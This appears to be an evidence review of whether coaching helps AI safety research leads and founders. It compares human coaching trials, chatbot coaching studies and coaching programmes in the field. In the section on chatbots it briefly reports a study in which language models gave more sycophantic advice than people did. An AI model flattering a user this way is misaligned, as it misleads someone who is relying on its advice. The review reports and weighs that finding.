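The physician trials make it plausible that a few hours of coaching can reduce burnout in people with demanding expert jobs. An organisation that offers mental health coaching to charity founders could reasonably cite them. The effect would probably be smaller among people who are coping well, because 73% of the trainees who completed the burnout questionnaire met the definition of burnout at the start.

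The students' trial suggests that a programme that works for one group may not work for another. Mann and colleagues kept the weekly themes and changed only the examples, and the effect on burnout disappeared. They suggest that the students had different worries, such as exams, debt and loneliness. AI safety researchers probably differ from physicians at least as much as medical students do. Individual coaching may transfer better than a fixed curriculum because clients bring their own problems, but none of these trials tested that.

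The founders' experiment has a different limitation. Regular goals and frequent feedback helped Indian software firms, where an extra employee is a reasonable sign of success, but a safety research group can grow quickly and still work on the wrong problem. Chatterji and colleagues cite research suggesting that close monitoring and evaluation could harm firms that depend on new knowledge. They looked for harmful micromanagement among their founders and found no sign of it, but a software team usually learns within weeks whether a feature works, while a research team may need a year to find out whether an idea was good. A research lead who checks progress against weekly targets could push people towards safer, smaller questions.

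Trials have therefore hardly tested whether coaching helps with the hardest parts of a research lead's job, such as deciding when to abandon a direction, how much freedom to give a junior colleague, and how to judge someone whose well-designed experiment found nothing. The PhD students in the Academy were working on their own careers, and the grant applicants on their own proposals. Neither trial measured how well anyone led other researchers.

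## Do the coach, the relationship or the number of sessions matter?

An organisation paying for coaching has to choose a coach, a number of sessions and a format. The best evidence would come from experiments that randomly assign people to, say, four or eight sessions. Hardly any exist, so reviewers mostly compare trials with one another. These comparisons can mislead, because a trial with ten sessions may also have had more experienced coaches or measured an outcome that is easier to change.

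### Four sessions or ten

De Haan and Nilsson compared 33 samples, controlling for the share of women in each. Each extra session was associated with a 0.04 larger effect, but this was not statistically significant. They conclude that the number of sessions hardly matters, and that buyers could save money by limiting coaching to between four and eight sessions. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the amount of coaching and its effect, whether they counted sessions (nine samples) or hours (eight samples).

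But at 0.04 per session, ten sessions would have an effect 0.24 higher than four, about as large as the whole benefit that colleagues are likely to notice. Given the published standard error of 0.02, this difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.5, so six more sessions might add nothing or might nearly double the average benefit.

For self-reported outcomes alone, the increase was 0.05 per session, which was statistically significant. This is almost the same as 0.04, and the two figures come from largely the same samples, so they don't show that extra sessions improve how coachees feel but not what they do. De Haan and Nilsson had too few samples with colleagues' ratings to run the same analysis on those.

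All of this evidence comes from comparing different studies. The closest to an experiment is the grant-writing trial, in which groups randomly assigned extra hours of individual coaching did not clearly win more grants.

### The co-regulation account

De Haan and Nilsson use what they call co-regulation to explain why the number of sessions might not matter. They think a coach and coachee constantly adjust to each other and to the time they have. A pair with four sessions might choose a smaller problem or get to the point sooner, and a pair who can decide how many sessions to have might stop once the result is good enough. Researchers have proposed the same explanation for psychotherapy, where patients who have a few sessions often improve about as much as those who have many.

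This account is plausible but hard to disprove. De Haan and Nilsson also write that coachees can gain something from every additional session, so the account would fit an effect that rises with the number of sessions as well as one that stays flat. They say that it correctly predicted five of their results, but these support it less than that suggests. Ordinary bias could also explain the larger effects in self-reports. The evidence that leaders benefit less is a negligible gap between leaders and students. They also report in their results section that the prediction about external, qualified coaches failed.

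One simpler explanation is that most of the benefit comes in the first few sessions. Another is that people need very different amounts of coaching, which would obscure any average link between the number of sessions and the benefit. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues favour this explanation. They also mention that simply having a coach could produce the benefit, but they think this is unlikely.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers would tell half the coachees that they have four sessions and the other half that they have eight, then measure progress after each session. If co-regulation is right, the four-session group should be further ahead after the fourth session, because people with less time would work faster. If most of the benefit comes early, both groups should have made equal progress by then, and the eight-session group's last four sessions should add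 little.

Until someone runs this experiment, it is reasonable to buy about six sessions and decide before the last one whether to continue. Little money is wasted if a few sessions are enough, and a new lead who needs more can buy them.

### Does a good relationship cause good results?

Coaches often say the relationship matters more than any technique. Researchers usually measure this relationship as the working alliance, the bond between coach and coachee and their agreement on goals and tasks. The standard questionnaire, adapted from psychotherapy, has 36 items, such as "I believe my coach is genuinely concerned for my welfare".

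*The relationship between working alliance and client outcomes in coaching* (Graßmann, Schölmerich and Schermuly, 2020) pooled 27 samples covering 3,563 coaching engagements. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.41 (confidence interval 0.34 to 0.48), so a coachee with an above-average alliance has about a 63% chance of an above-average outcome. The correlation was similar for experienced and inexperienced coaches, and for short and long engagements.

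The correlation is hard to doubt given the number of samples, but it doesn't show that a better relationship causes better results. A coachee who is making progress may like her coach more because of it. An optimistic coachee may give high ratings to the coach, the sessions and her own progress.

Finding out more requires measuring the same people repeatedly. *New findings on the effectiveness of the coaching relationship*, by de Haan, Molyn and Nilsson, describes a trial that did this with business-school students in London. The researchers invited 3,097 students, and 226 volunteered. They randomly assigned 105 to six roughly monthly sessions with an accredited coach and another 105 to a waiting list, and collected data eight times.

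Students with a strong alliance rated their coaching as more effective from beginning to end, but their ratings did not rise any faster. Suppose one student rates the coaching at 6.0 out of 7 early on and 6.5 at the end, while another goes from 4.0 to 4.5. If the first student also reports a better alliance, alliance will correlate with the final rating, although both students gained half a point. In a study that measured everyone only at the end, the whole difference would seem to be due to the relationship.

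De Haan and colleagues infer that the questionnaire mostly measures the coachee's general ability to relate to people. That would explain why coaches and coachees barely agree about how good their alliance is. In *The Working Alliance in Coaching*, Gessnitzer and Kauffeld (2015) also filmed 31 coach-coachee pairs and found that how they behaved towards each other, for instance in agreeing on goals, did not correlate with their questionnaire answers.

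The outcome measure has a related problem. Coachees rate whether coaching has created "reflective space" and new insight, led to new behaviour, and been successful overall, and those who like their coach will probably give high ratings. The scale also makes comparisons with a waiting list hard to interpret, because people on the list have had no coaching to rate. Line managers used the same scale in the trial with women leaders at a healthcare company. De Haan and colleagues report an effect above 1 on the managers' ratings, but this is weak evidence that the leaders managed better.

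Still, the student trial does not rule out a real effect of the relationship. Students could rate their alliance only after the first session, so any benefit from getting on well in that session would be included in their starting level. Their alliance ratings also predicted later effectiveness ratings in most periods, whereas effectiveness did not predict later alliance. We would expect the reverse if students had simply warmed to their coach because things were going well. In psychotherapy, where there is more research, one study with repeated measurements found a small link between alliance and later improvement, and another found that alliance predicted improvement from session to session.

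A separate study with better timing had similar results to the student trial. *It's a match!* (Solms, van Vianen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 people in a Dutch healthcare coaching programme before, halfway through and about a month after their coaching. A strong alliance at the halfway point predicted satisfaction afterwards, but it did not predict progress on goals once the researchers had allowed for progress at the start.

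The relationship probably has some causal effect, but much less than a correlation of 0.41 suggests. So a new lead who enjoys her sessions should still check whether anything has changed in her team.

### Qualifications, and coaches inside the organisation

The abstract of de Haan and Nilsson's review says that effects are larger with qualified coaches outside leadership coaching. Their own tests don't support this. They sorted the trials by type of coach and found no significant differences:

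| Type of coach | Samples | People | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified or accredited | 15 | 1,011 | 0.62 (0.40 to 0.83) |
| Trained internal | 8 | 373 | 0.88 (0.32 to 1.45) |
| Students | 4 | 158 | 0.51 (−0.06 to 1.09) |

The internal coaches had the highest average, although the nurses' trial probably accounts for some of that. The figure for student coaches seems to be wrong, because the number of people and the reported variation fit three samples rather than four, all coached by psychology master's students. The missing trial appears to be the one in which undergraduates coached one another, which had an effect of 0.02. Including it would lower the average to about 0.4. Some training may therefore help, but one trial with 30 people can't establish that.

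The categories are also unreliable. De Haan and Nilsson list the coaches in the healthcare trial as experienced, qualified executive coaches. But de Haan and colleagues describe the coaches who gave the individual sessions as internal coaches with three to 20 days of formal training, most of them line managers with another job in the company. That trial still had one of the largest effects among leaders, so if the result is even roughly right, long training is not essential.

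Other comparisons of internal and external coaches have had conflicting results. The 2016 meta-analysis by Jones, Woods and Guillaume found larger effects with internal coaches. Jones, Woods and Zhou (2018), in *Boundary conditions of workplace coaching outcomes*, surveyed 161 coachees and found that those with external coaches rated the benefit to their well-being at work higher, at 3.72 out of five compared with 3.43 for those with internal coaches. They suggest that people speak more freely to an outsider. But they recruited through a network of coaches, had no control group, and measured everyone only once. People with external coaches may also have given higher ratings because they had chosen their coach.

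For a small AI safety organisation, confidentiality is a better reason to hire an external coach than any of these figures. In a group of 20, an internal coach would know every colleague the lead wanted to talk about.

Nobody has properly tested whether credentials or psychological training make a coach better. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues note that very few studies report whether the coaches had a certificate. A little experimental evidence on coaching style comes from Williams and Lowman's trial of goal-focused and process-focused coaching with managers. The difference between the two was well within what chance could produce, so the trial gives no reason to prefer either.

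Individual coaches may well differ more in effectiveness than types of coach do. The student trial could not measure this because each of its 105 coaches had only one student, so a good result might have been due to either the coach or the student. Researchers would need to randomly assign several clients to each coach and see whether some coaches' clients consistently do better.

### Feedback, video calls and groups

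Many programmes begin with 360-degree feedback, but the 2016 meta-analysis found worse results in studies that combined coaching with feedback from several sources. This is another comparison between studies, so the feedback may not be the cause. Programmes that collect colleagues' ratings at the start are more likely to use them as the outcome, and colleagues report smaller improvements than coachees do. Feedback could also do some harm by drawing attention away from the goals the coachee cares about most. No trial in these reviews seems to have tested this by giving feedback to a random half of its coachees.

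De Haan and colleagues describe a study of what coaching adds to feedback. Nieminen and colleagues (2013) followed 469 managers who all received 360-degree feedback, 227 of whom also had four or five coaching sessions. Direct reports, peers and supervisors saw about the same improvement in both groups, but only the coached managers thought they had improved (an effect of 0.21). The company did not assign managers to the groups at random, and the coached managers had more often been promoted recently. They may have had harder jobs to adjust to, so the study could have missed a real benefit. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about judging a coaching programme by the coachees' opinions.

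The evidence on video calls is thin but mildly reassuring. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues found an average effect of 0.48 for coaching in person and 0.35 for virtual coaching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the virtual figure comes from two studies, one with 1,005 people and one with 15, so it depends almost entirely on the larger study, which relied on self-reports. In their survey, Jones and colleagues found the best ratings for well-being among people who combined meetings in person with calls or emails, but they point out that these people may have had more contact with their coach. Calls give AI safety researchers a much wider choice of coaches, which probably outweighs any small loss in effectiveness.

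Group coaching is cheaper per person, and consultancies sell it on that basis. Bajorek and Carter (2025), in *Group coaching*, find little empirical research on its purpose or effects at work. De Haan and Nilsson's pool includes two trials of life coaching in groups, with effects of 1.38 and 1.09. Both measured how members of the public rated their own goals and well-being, so they are weak evidence about leading a team. Group coaching is also harder in a small field, where a lead may not want to discuss a struggling colleague in front of people who might later hire him.

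### Does the coach need to know the research?

No trial has compared coaches who have done research themselves with coaches who know little about it, though AI safety researchers work with both. The closest evidence comes from the survey by Jones and colleagues, who graded people's jobs by how much preparation they require. Overall, coaching was not more useful in the jobs that require the most preparation, but people in those jobs reported better results with an external coach than with an internal one.

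Jones and colleagues give two possible reasons. An external coach might have experience of the coachee's specialism, or might have seen many organisations and so be less bound by the habits of one. The first is a reason for a buyer to choose a specialist, and the second a generalist. The finding is also fragile. About 24 people had jobs in the top category and about 27 had internal coaches, so perhaps only four or five were in both groups.

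De Haan and Nilsson mention a study by Sue-Chan and Latham (2004) in which students coached by a faculty instructor got higher grades than those coached by a fellow student. The students also found the instructor more credible. But an instructor knows the subject and what examiners look for, so the higher grades may be due to good teaching rather than good coaching.

Without a direct test of whether a coach needs technical knowledge, it makes sense to start from the client's problem. Suppose a lead says that her team resists her research direction. A coach without technical knowledge can help her find out what her colleagues think and prepare for a difficult conversation, but he can't tell whether they resist because the direction is bad. A coach who knows the field might notice, but he might also spend the session arguing about the research. He is also more likely to know her colleagues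 or funders, which could make her less candid.

A lead who mainly needs help with delegation, conflict or confidence probably doesn't need a technical coach. It should be enough for the coach to understand how research differs from other work, for instance that a competent person can spend six months on an experiment that fails. For decisions about the research itself, the lead would do better to ask a senior researcher.

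### Matching by profile or by trial session

Organisations often match people to coaches by characteristics such as personality, background or gender. De Haan and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence this improves results, but De Haan and Nilsson cite two studies that found a small benefit for pairs of the same gender. ScienceForWork's *What we do (and don’t) know*, a summary for practitioners, rates the evidence on similarity as less clear than the evidence on trust and motivation.

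Solms and colleagues asked coachees in their healthcare programme how similar they felt to their coach, whether the coach had generally desirable qualities, and whether the coach had the particular qualities they themselves wanted. Only the last predicted more progress on goals. Coachees who felt similar to their coach reported a better alliance but, unexpectedly, were less satisfied with the coaching. Similarity may therefore be the wrong criterion for a researcher choosing a coach.

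Solms and colleagues recommend letting coachees choose from a selection of coaches. This is sensible, but their study doesn't show that people can choose well. The coachees judged the match after experiencing the coaching, so "my coach gave me what I needed" partly reflects how well the coaching went. Nobody knows whether they could have predicted the match from an introductory call.

Tee Barnett, who trains coaches, has run a matching service for people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources) and related communities. Applicants describe their needs and say which of nine coaches they prefer. Up to three coaches then offer a free introductory call, and the applicant decides. Barnett cites research on alliance to justify the emphasis on fit. His argument assumes that a good alliance improves results, for which the evidence is mixed, and that a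 call helps people find one, which is untested.

A trial session still seems better than a profile, mainly because it is cheap and shows how the coach works. But an hour's conversation mostly reveals whether two people like each other, and liking predicts satisfaction better than it predicts progress. The lead could get more out of the session by writing down beforehand what she wants from a coach, such as blunt challenge or experience of managing researchers, and by bringing a real problem to the call. A matching service could test whether choosing a coach helps by letting a random half of its applicants choose among three coaches and assigning one of the same three to each of the others.

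## Can an AI coach do the work of a human coach?

An AI coach is a chatbot that asks about a person's goals, helps them plan the next step and later asks how it went. It costs very little, and a new team lead can use it at midnight before a difficult meeting. The two main comparisons with human coaches had opposite results, and both used chatbots much weaker than today's.

### A scripted chatbot for students

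*Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) compares two trials with British business-school students. In the London trial, which began in 2017, 105 students had a human coach. In the second, which began in November 2019, 134 students could use a chatbot called Vici and another 134 could not.

Vici followed a script. It asked whether a goal was important and feasible, helped the student commit to specific actions, and asked about progress and obstacles at later check-ins. Students in both trials regularly rated how far they had achieved two goals and how difficult the goals were, and the researchers multiplied the achievement and difficulty ratings.

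Going by the published averages, both coached groups were about 0.5 standard deviations ahead of their control groups after six months. Three months later, Vici's users were still about 0.6 ahead, but the students with human coaches were only 0.14 ahead, mainly because their control group had caught up. Terblanche and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was as effective as human coaches at helping people reach their goals.

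That conclusion goes too far, because the trials did not randomly assign students to a human coach or to Vici. They took place two years apart, and the second overlapped with the pandemic. The analysis also left out 45% of the students in the Vici trial, compared with 15% in the other. The comparison between Vici and its own control group is fairer, and it suggests that a simple script can help students with their goals. According to Coaching at Work (2022), Vici did not improve their resilience or well-being.

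Students who used Vici more often made about twice as much progress as the rest. Terblanche and colleagues infer that frequent use led to more progress, but students who were doing well may have been happier to report their progress.

### Leaders with a human coach or a chatbot

The 2026 trial by de Haan and colleagues is a better test because it randomly assigned people from the same pool to a human coach, a chatbot or a waiting list. After four weeks, the leaders with human coaches rated their first goal 65% achieved on average, compared with 55% in the chatbot group and 50% on the waiting list.

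| Outcome, as rated by the leaders | Human coach compared with waiting list | Chatbot compared with waiting list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on first goal | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Success on second goal | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Self-efficacy | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Lower stress | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| Cognitive hardiness (resilience under stress) | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The human-coached group's lead was significant for everything except hardiness. The chatbot group's lead was significant only for self-efficacy, and that result may well be due to chance. The paper's title mentions well-being, but the leaders completed the well-being questionnaire only before the coaching, so the closest result is for stress.

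De Haan and colleagues conclude that only human coaching was effective. But the chatbot group had just 37 people, so the confidence interval around its effect of 0.20 runs from about −0.25 to 0.65. The chatbot may therefore have done nothing, or helped about as much as the human coaches appeared to.

The published table compares both coached groups with the waiting list but not with each other. Judging by the averages, the human coaches' advantage over the chatbot was about 0.4 for the first goal, which could be chance, and about 0.5 for the second, which would probably just reach significance. So the human coaches probably did better, but how much better is very uncertain.

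The chatbot group also had much less coaching. The researchers asked them to use the chatbot for an hour a week, but they averaged about five conversations of 18 minutes each, or roughly an hour and a half in total. Human coaches offered four hours. Among the 25 leaders who used the chatbot more than minimally, the effects on the two goals were 0.42 and 0.25. Those 25 may have been unusually keen, so these figures could overstate the chatbot's effect. Low use is also a real disadvantage for an employer, since an appointment with a person is harder to skip.

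Leaders who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be more stressed (a correlation of 0.40), and time spent correlated with no other outcome. Stressed leaders may have turned to the chatbot more often, or the correlation may be due to chance. De Haan and colleagues suggest that less stressed people may have used it more, but that would produce a negative correlation.

Disappointment at getting the chatbot could explain part of the gap. The company had offered everyone free sessions with an experienced coach, and four of the leaders who got the chatbot asked for a human instead. De Haan and colleagues think this mattered little, citing Barger's avatar experiment, *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*. But the coaches in that experiment were all human, so it tested only how the label "AI" affected an otherwise good conversation.

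Four weeks may also have been too short. In the earlier student trial, Vici's users had made no more progress than the control group after one or two months, and their lead became significant only after six. The leaders in the chatbot group still hadn't improved significantly a month after the trial's coaching period ended, but by then they had little reason to keep using the chatbot.

The researchers' interests could have biased the trial in either direction. De Haan's ties to coaching and to the coachees probably favoured the human coaches, while Terblanche had a stake in the chatbot. The researchers also didn't preregister their analysis.

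### A chatbot from May 2024

The chatbot in this trial ran on WhatsApp and combined a script with a language model. The script set the topics, and the model wrote questions and summaries that fitted what the user had said. The paper doesn't name the model.

*A pilot study on the role of artificial intelligence coaching* (Lekay and Terblanche, 2026) describes a similar WhatsApp coach that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The leaders' trial began in early May 2024, before GPT-4o came out on 13 May, so its chatbot must have at least started with an older model.

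A better model might not have changed the results for goals. *Smooth Talking* (Terblanche, 2024) compared a scripted coaching chatbot with one that used generative AI. People accepted the generative version more readily, but goal attainment did not differ significantly, perhaps because asking about a goal every week doesn't require much intelligence.

Helping a lead understand why her team has stopped disagreeing with her probably does. De Haan and colleagues write that even the newest chatbots are superficial and forgetful, but they tested only one chatbot. Models have improved so much since May 2024 that the trial is weak evidence about what a good AI coach could do now.

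### What language models add to a list of questions

The most useful trial with a more recent model compared it with both a questionnaire and no help. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) randomised 517 employed adults who were asked to set three career goals. One group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The second answered written questions on the same topics, and the third only typed in their goals.

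Two weeks later, people who had talked to Leon reported more progress than those who had no help, with an effect size of 0.33. The questionnaire's effect size was 0.24, which was not quite significant. The difference between Leon and the questionnaire was 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. A good questionnaire may therefore provide much of the benefit of a single conversation with a chatbot.

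Leon made people feel more accountable for their goals than the questionnaire did (0.43), and their goals were more specific. Schimpf and colleagues think accountability is the chatbot's main advantage. This is plausible, but they randomised who talked to Leon and not how accountable people felt, so determined people may both feel more accountable and make more progress. The analysis also covered only 323 of the 517 people, although similar shares of each group dropped out between the two surveys.

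People act on what chatbots tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Some of them may have been polite or misremembered, because 60% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

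For founders, the quality of the advice matters more than whether they follow it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom could consult a business assistant that used GPT-4. According to the published version, the assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

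The two groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose to act on different parts of it. This is a problem for new founders, who have the most to learn and may be the least able to tell which suggestions suit their organisation.

Chatbots may also agree too readily. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a comparison by Cheng and colleagues in which several language models gave more sycophantic advice than people did. A lead who describes a dispute usually gives only her own side, whether to a chatbot or a human coach, but a human coach may ask what she did to cause the problem, as the coach of the vague charity director did. She can ask a chatbot to argue her colleague's case, but she has to think of that herself.

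### Rehearsing a difficult conversation

A chatbot can also play a colleague so that a lead can practise telling him his project is failing. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found that, on four of six measures, personalised feedback from an AI coach improved people's empathic communication more than a training video did. This is encouraging, although it is easier to do better in an exercise than with an upset colleague.

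Managers already use such tools widely. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a system for rehearsing difficult conversations aloud. In one deployment, tens of thousands of managers had access to it. Its developers acknowledge that they haven't shown that practice improves real conversations. The system assesses only managers' words, so it would miss a cold or impatient tone.

A simpler aid, such as a handbook, may be as good as an AI coach for some purposes. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) compared a purpose-built AI coach, ChatGPT and a handbook in a study of 267 people. The AI coach reduced fear of negotiating, but the handbook was easier to use and left people feeling more capable. Some users found the AI's advice long-winded and fragmented. The best preparation may be to read a short guide and then rehearse.

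### A larger trial without an uncoached group

A trial now under way will provide better evidence on whether human or AI coaching is more effective. De Vaan, Lobo and Srivastava (2026) registered the trial, *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, in June 2026. They plan to randomly assign about 200 people in a leadership programme at a large financial firm, half to a certified human coach and half to an AI tool built for leadership coaching. The coaching is due to end in March 2027.

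Most of the main outcomes are self-reports, such as confidence as a leader and willingness to risk looking foolish by taking the lead. But supervisors will also rate everyone's job performance before and after the coaching. De Vaan and colleagues have published their choice of main outcomes in advance and will include everyone in the main analysis, whether or not they use the coaching. They did not predict which kind of coaching would do better.

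With 200 people, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations, the measure used for other trials here. That is equivalent to 0.396 when measured against the spread left after accounting for people's starting scores. If human coaching raised supervisors' ratings by 0.25 standard deviations and AI coaching did nothing, the trial would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. De Vaan and colleagues are looking for a second site, and with 400 people the chance would be about 80%.

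The trial has no uncoached group, so similar results for the two kinds of coaching would be hard to interpret. If the average rating rose from 3.4 to 3.6 in both groups, both kinds of coaching could have helped equally, or neither could have helped and everyone could have improved after nine more months in the job.

Similar results wouldn't show that AI and human coaching were equally good. If the two groups had identical results, the confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −0.24 to 0.24. Human coaching could therefore be better by nearly the whole benefit that colleagues are likely to notice.

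In some fields, researchers can omit an untreated group because earlier trials have shown that the standard treatment works. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* summarises a 2025 trial in which 12.6% of people in an AI-led prevention programme reached a combined target for weight and exercise, compared with 12.4% in a human-led one. The human-led approach has a strong record against a placebo, so the similar result suggests that the AI programme works too. Leadership coaching has no such record. The prediction interval for a new coaching programme includes zero, so we can't assume that the human coaches at this firm will help.

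A clear difference between the groups would be easier to use because it would show that the choice of coach matters at this firm, though the worse option might still be better than no coaching. Comparing both groups with another 100 people on a waiting list would have shown whether each option was better than no coaching.

### Between sessions with a human coach

Many researchers suggest using a human coach for difficult conversations and a chatbot for reminders and progress checks. Big Think reports that Terblanche, whose chatbot is now a commercial product, recommends AI for support between sessions with a human coach. This combination fits the evidence on goals and accountability, and it requires less of the chatbot than replacing the coach would.

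In the study by Lekay and Terblanche, ten people in South African asset management used an AI coaching chatbot for four weeks. In interviews, they valued its regular prompts and being able to use it in stressful moments, but missed the empathy and deeper insight of a human. With so few participants and no control group, the study can't show that the chatbot improved anything.

Nobody seems to have run a trial in which everyone has a human coach and a random half also use a chatbot between sessions. In health coaching, *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* found only one study that measured psychological well-being in a programme combining human and AI coaching.

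A lead can still cheaply try using a chatbot between coaching sessions. At the end of a session, she might agree with her coach to give one colleague franker feedback that week. She could then rehearse with the chatbot and have it ask her on Friday whether she gave the feedback. A calendar reminder and a sheet of questions might work just as well.

### Unpublished research and private conversations

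The company that runs an AI coach may store everything a user types, and the user's employer may have access to some of it. Human coaches also hear sensitive things, but they don't usually keep a searchable transcript. TrainingZone presents employers' access as an opportunity, because organisations could use the conversations to summarise individuals and common themes. A lead who expects her director to see such a summary is unlikely to mention that she is thinking of leaving.

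Training Journal's *Should we be buying AI coaching in 2026, or stick with human?* advises buyers to make sure the contract states what data the tool collects, how the provider stores it and who can see it. An AI safety organisation should also ask whether the provider trains models on the conversations, and how soon it deletes them.

Researchers have to protect confidential work as well as their own privacy. A lead who asks for help with a stalled project may describe an idea that another group could publish first. If she works at an AI company and uses a competitor's chatbot, she may be sending that competitor her employer's unpublished results. Some safety research also includes methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, and those methods could do harm if they leaked.

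Most coaching problems don't require these details. "I need to tell someone that his project isn't working" is enough to plan or rehearse the conversation. Leaving out a colleague's name may not protect him, though, because in a team of six, "our only interpretability researcher" identifies him too. When the technical details do matter, the lead should use a system her employer has approved for confidential research, run a model on her own hardware, or talk to a senior colleague who already knows the project.

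## What coaching is offered to AI safety researchers and founders, and who pays for it?

AI safety has more people who want to do research than people who can supervise it. MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a shortage of senior people who can supervise was limiting growth. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, so even organisations with money to spare tend to hire only people who need little supervision.

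In 31 earlier interviews for MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues found in 2024 that organisations with 10 to 30 staff needed managers most. These organisations most wanted "Amplifiers", people who know enough to do research but are best at communicating and at managing people and projects. In smaller organisations, the founders usually had those skills. Commenting on the findings, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, wrote that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager.

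In the same discussion, one of the interviewers estimated that each manager makes room for five to ten more researchers. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If half of them found jobs in the field, they would need roughly 100 to 250 more managers at that ratio.

Many of those managers will come from inside the field. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, cites two surveys in which AI safety organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations jobs. Because few experienced managers know the field well, many organisations instead promote early-career staff, who may have hardly managed anyone before. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate with the right strategic judgement.

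The evidence that AI safety lacks leaders is mostly anecdotal. Zurek found no systematic data on the question, and much of the public information comes from MATS and a few other organisations. The shortage could also be larger than it looks, because a researcher who takes a vacant leadership post out of duty fills the vacancy even if she is badly suited to the job.

A shortage of managers is also a weak argument for coaching in particular. According to yams and colleagues, management coaching may help Amplifiers, but people learn management skills mainly through ordinary work, and plenty of people in the wider job market already have them. An organisation that can hire such a person may not need to turn a researcher into a manager.

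### What changes when a researcher becomes a lead

Suppose a researcher takes over a team of eight. Meeting each person for an hour a week and reading their work for half an hour takes 12 hours, nearly a third of a 40-hour week, before any hiring, planning or meetings with other teams. She also has to hand over experiments that she could do faster herself, and her success now depends on other people's results.

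Coaching is best suited to problems that a client has the information and authority to solve but keeps avoiding. A coach who has worked with several EA organisations had a client who didn't enforce minimum standards during new employees' probation, because it felt unkind to judge people so soon. When they looked back, they found that the organisation had let go of every employee who fell short, but only some months later. The client agreed that the delay had been costly, and less kind than an early decision.

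Another client tracked her time and found that she spent 75% of it on tasks she should have delegated, automated or ignored. She and the coach worked through the reasons, and she eventually set aside two hours a day for her most important work. Both stories come from an advertisement for coaching, so they can't show how often coaching works, but many new leads will recognise the problems.

Conflict is another suitable topic for coaching. Some people yams and colleagues interviewed had noticed that researchers with strong vision and taste tended to be worse at compromise. Most small AI safety organisations form around one such person's ideas. A coach could help a founder find out why her colleagues object to a plan and decide which objections to accept.

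Research judgement is much harder to coach, and a lead who wants help with it needs a senior researcher more than a coach. MATS describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the most difficult to develop. Research taste means recognising promising directions, choosing projects of the right size and setting priorities without constant guidance.

Coaching can't make up for missing staff either. If the lead with eight reports should have four, better delegation will save her a few hours, but the team still needs another supervisor. Google DeepMind has divided the job between people managers and research leads, and other growing organisations have done something similar, according to yams and colleagues. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* recommends research management to people with experience as executive coaches, among others, since a good research manager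 needn't be a great researcher. An overstretched team may benefit more from hiring a coach as a full-time research manager than from buying six coaching sessions.

Founders have all of these problems and also have to raise money, hire the first staff and deal with a board. Zurek points out that in most fields people compete to become leaders, whereas in AI safety a founder often gets no more status or pay than a technical researcher and takes on much more risk. A founder may reasonably wonder whether she wants the job, and she can discuss this more easily with an outsider than with her staff or donors.

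Organisations told MATS that they expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. A lead might then have fewer people to manage and more AI-generated work to judge. Research judgement would become a larger part of the job, so coaching would be relevant to less of it.

### Coaching for individuals

AI safety organisations with the budget can hire ordinary executive coaches. A handful of coaches also cater specifically to people in AI safety or effective altruism. These specialists usually charge less and need less explanation of the client's work.

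Some coaches focus on productivity. Lynette Bye's EA Coaching helps people set priorities and do more focused work, and her clients report gaining many productive hours. This suits researchers who control their own time. It helps team leads with only part of their job, which also includes resolving conflicts between colleagues.

Glass's *TRAILBLAZERS* (2024) offered leadership coaching to women working on global problems such as risks from AI and pandemics. New managers, team leads, students and founders could apply. Participants had six one-hour sessions over 12 weeks, with messages in between. The full price was £1,259, or about £210 a session, and participants got a discount of 25% to 100%, depending on their finances. Even the full price is about a tenth of the $15,000 that Grover and Furnham give as the low end for six months of coaching in an organisation. Glass did not offer career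 planning or mentoring in the client's own field.

John Salter's programme for founders of effective altruism (EA) charities deals with mental health. He picked and trained coaches who had done well with other EA clients, and founders heard about them through incubators and friends. According to Salter, about 90% of those who attended a first session completed the programme, and about half went on to work on another problem. These figures are high for busy people and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the coaching. They show that founders thought the programme was worth their time, but not how many would have recovered without it. The programme has since closed to new clients because it is full.

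### Groups, retreats and whole teams

The High Impact Leadership Coaching Trial, which began in October 2023, was the most ambitious attempt to coach EA leaders as a group. Five to ten founders and senior directors were to meet online for two hours every other week, for 12 sessions over six months. They would discuss topics such as delegation, recruitment, goals and feedback, try out changes at work and report back. An experienced business coach led the programme, and three coaches from the EA community, including Tee Barnett, were to run some sessions.

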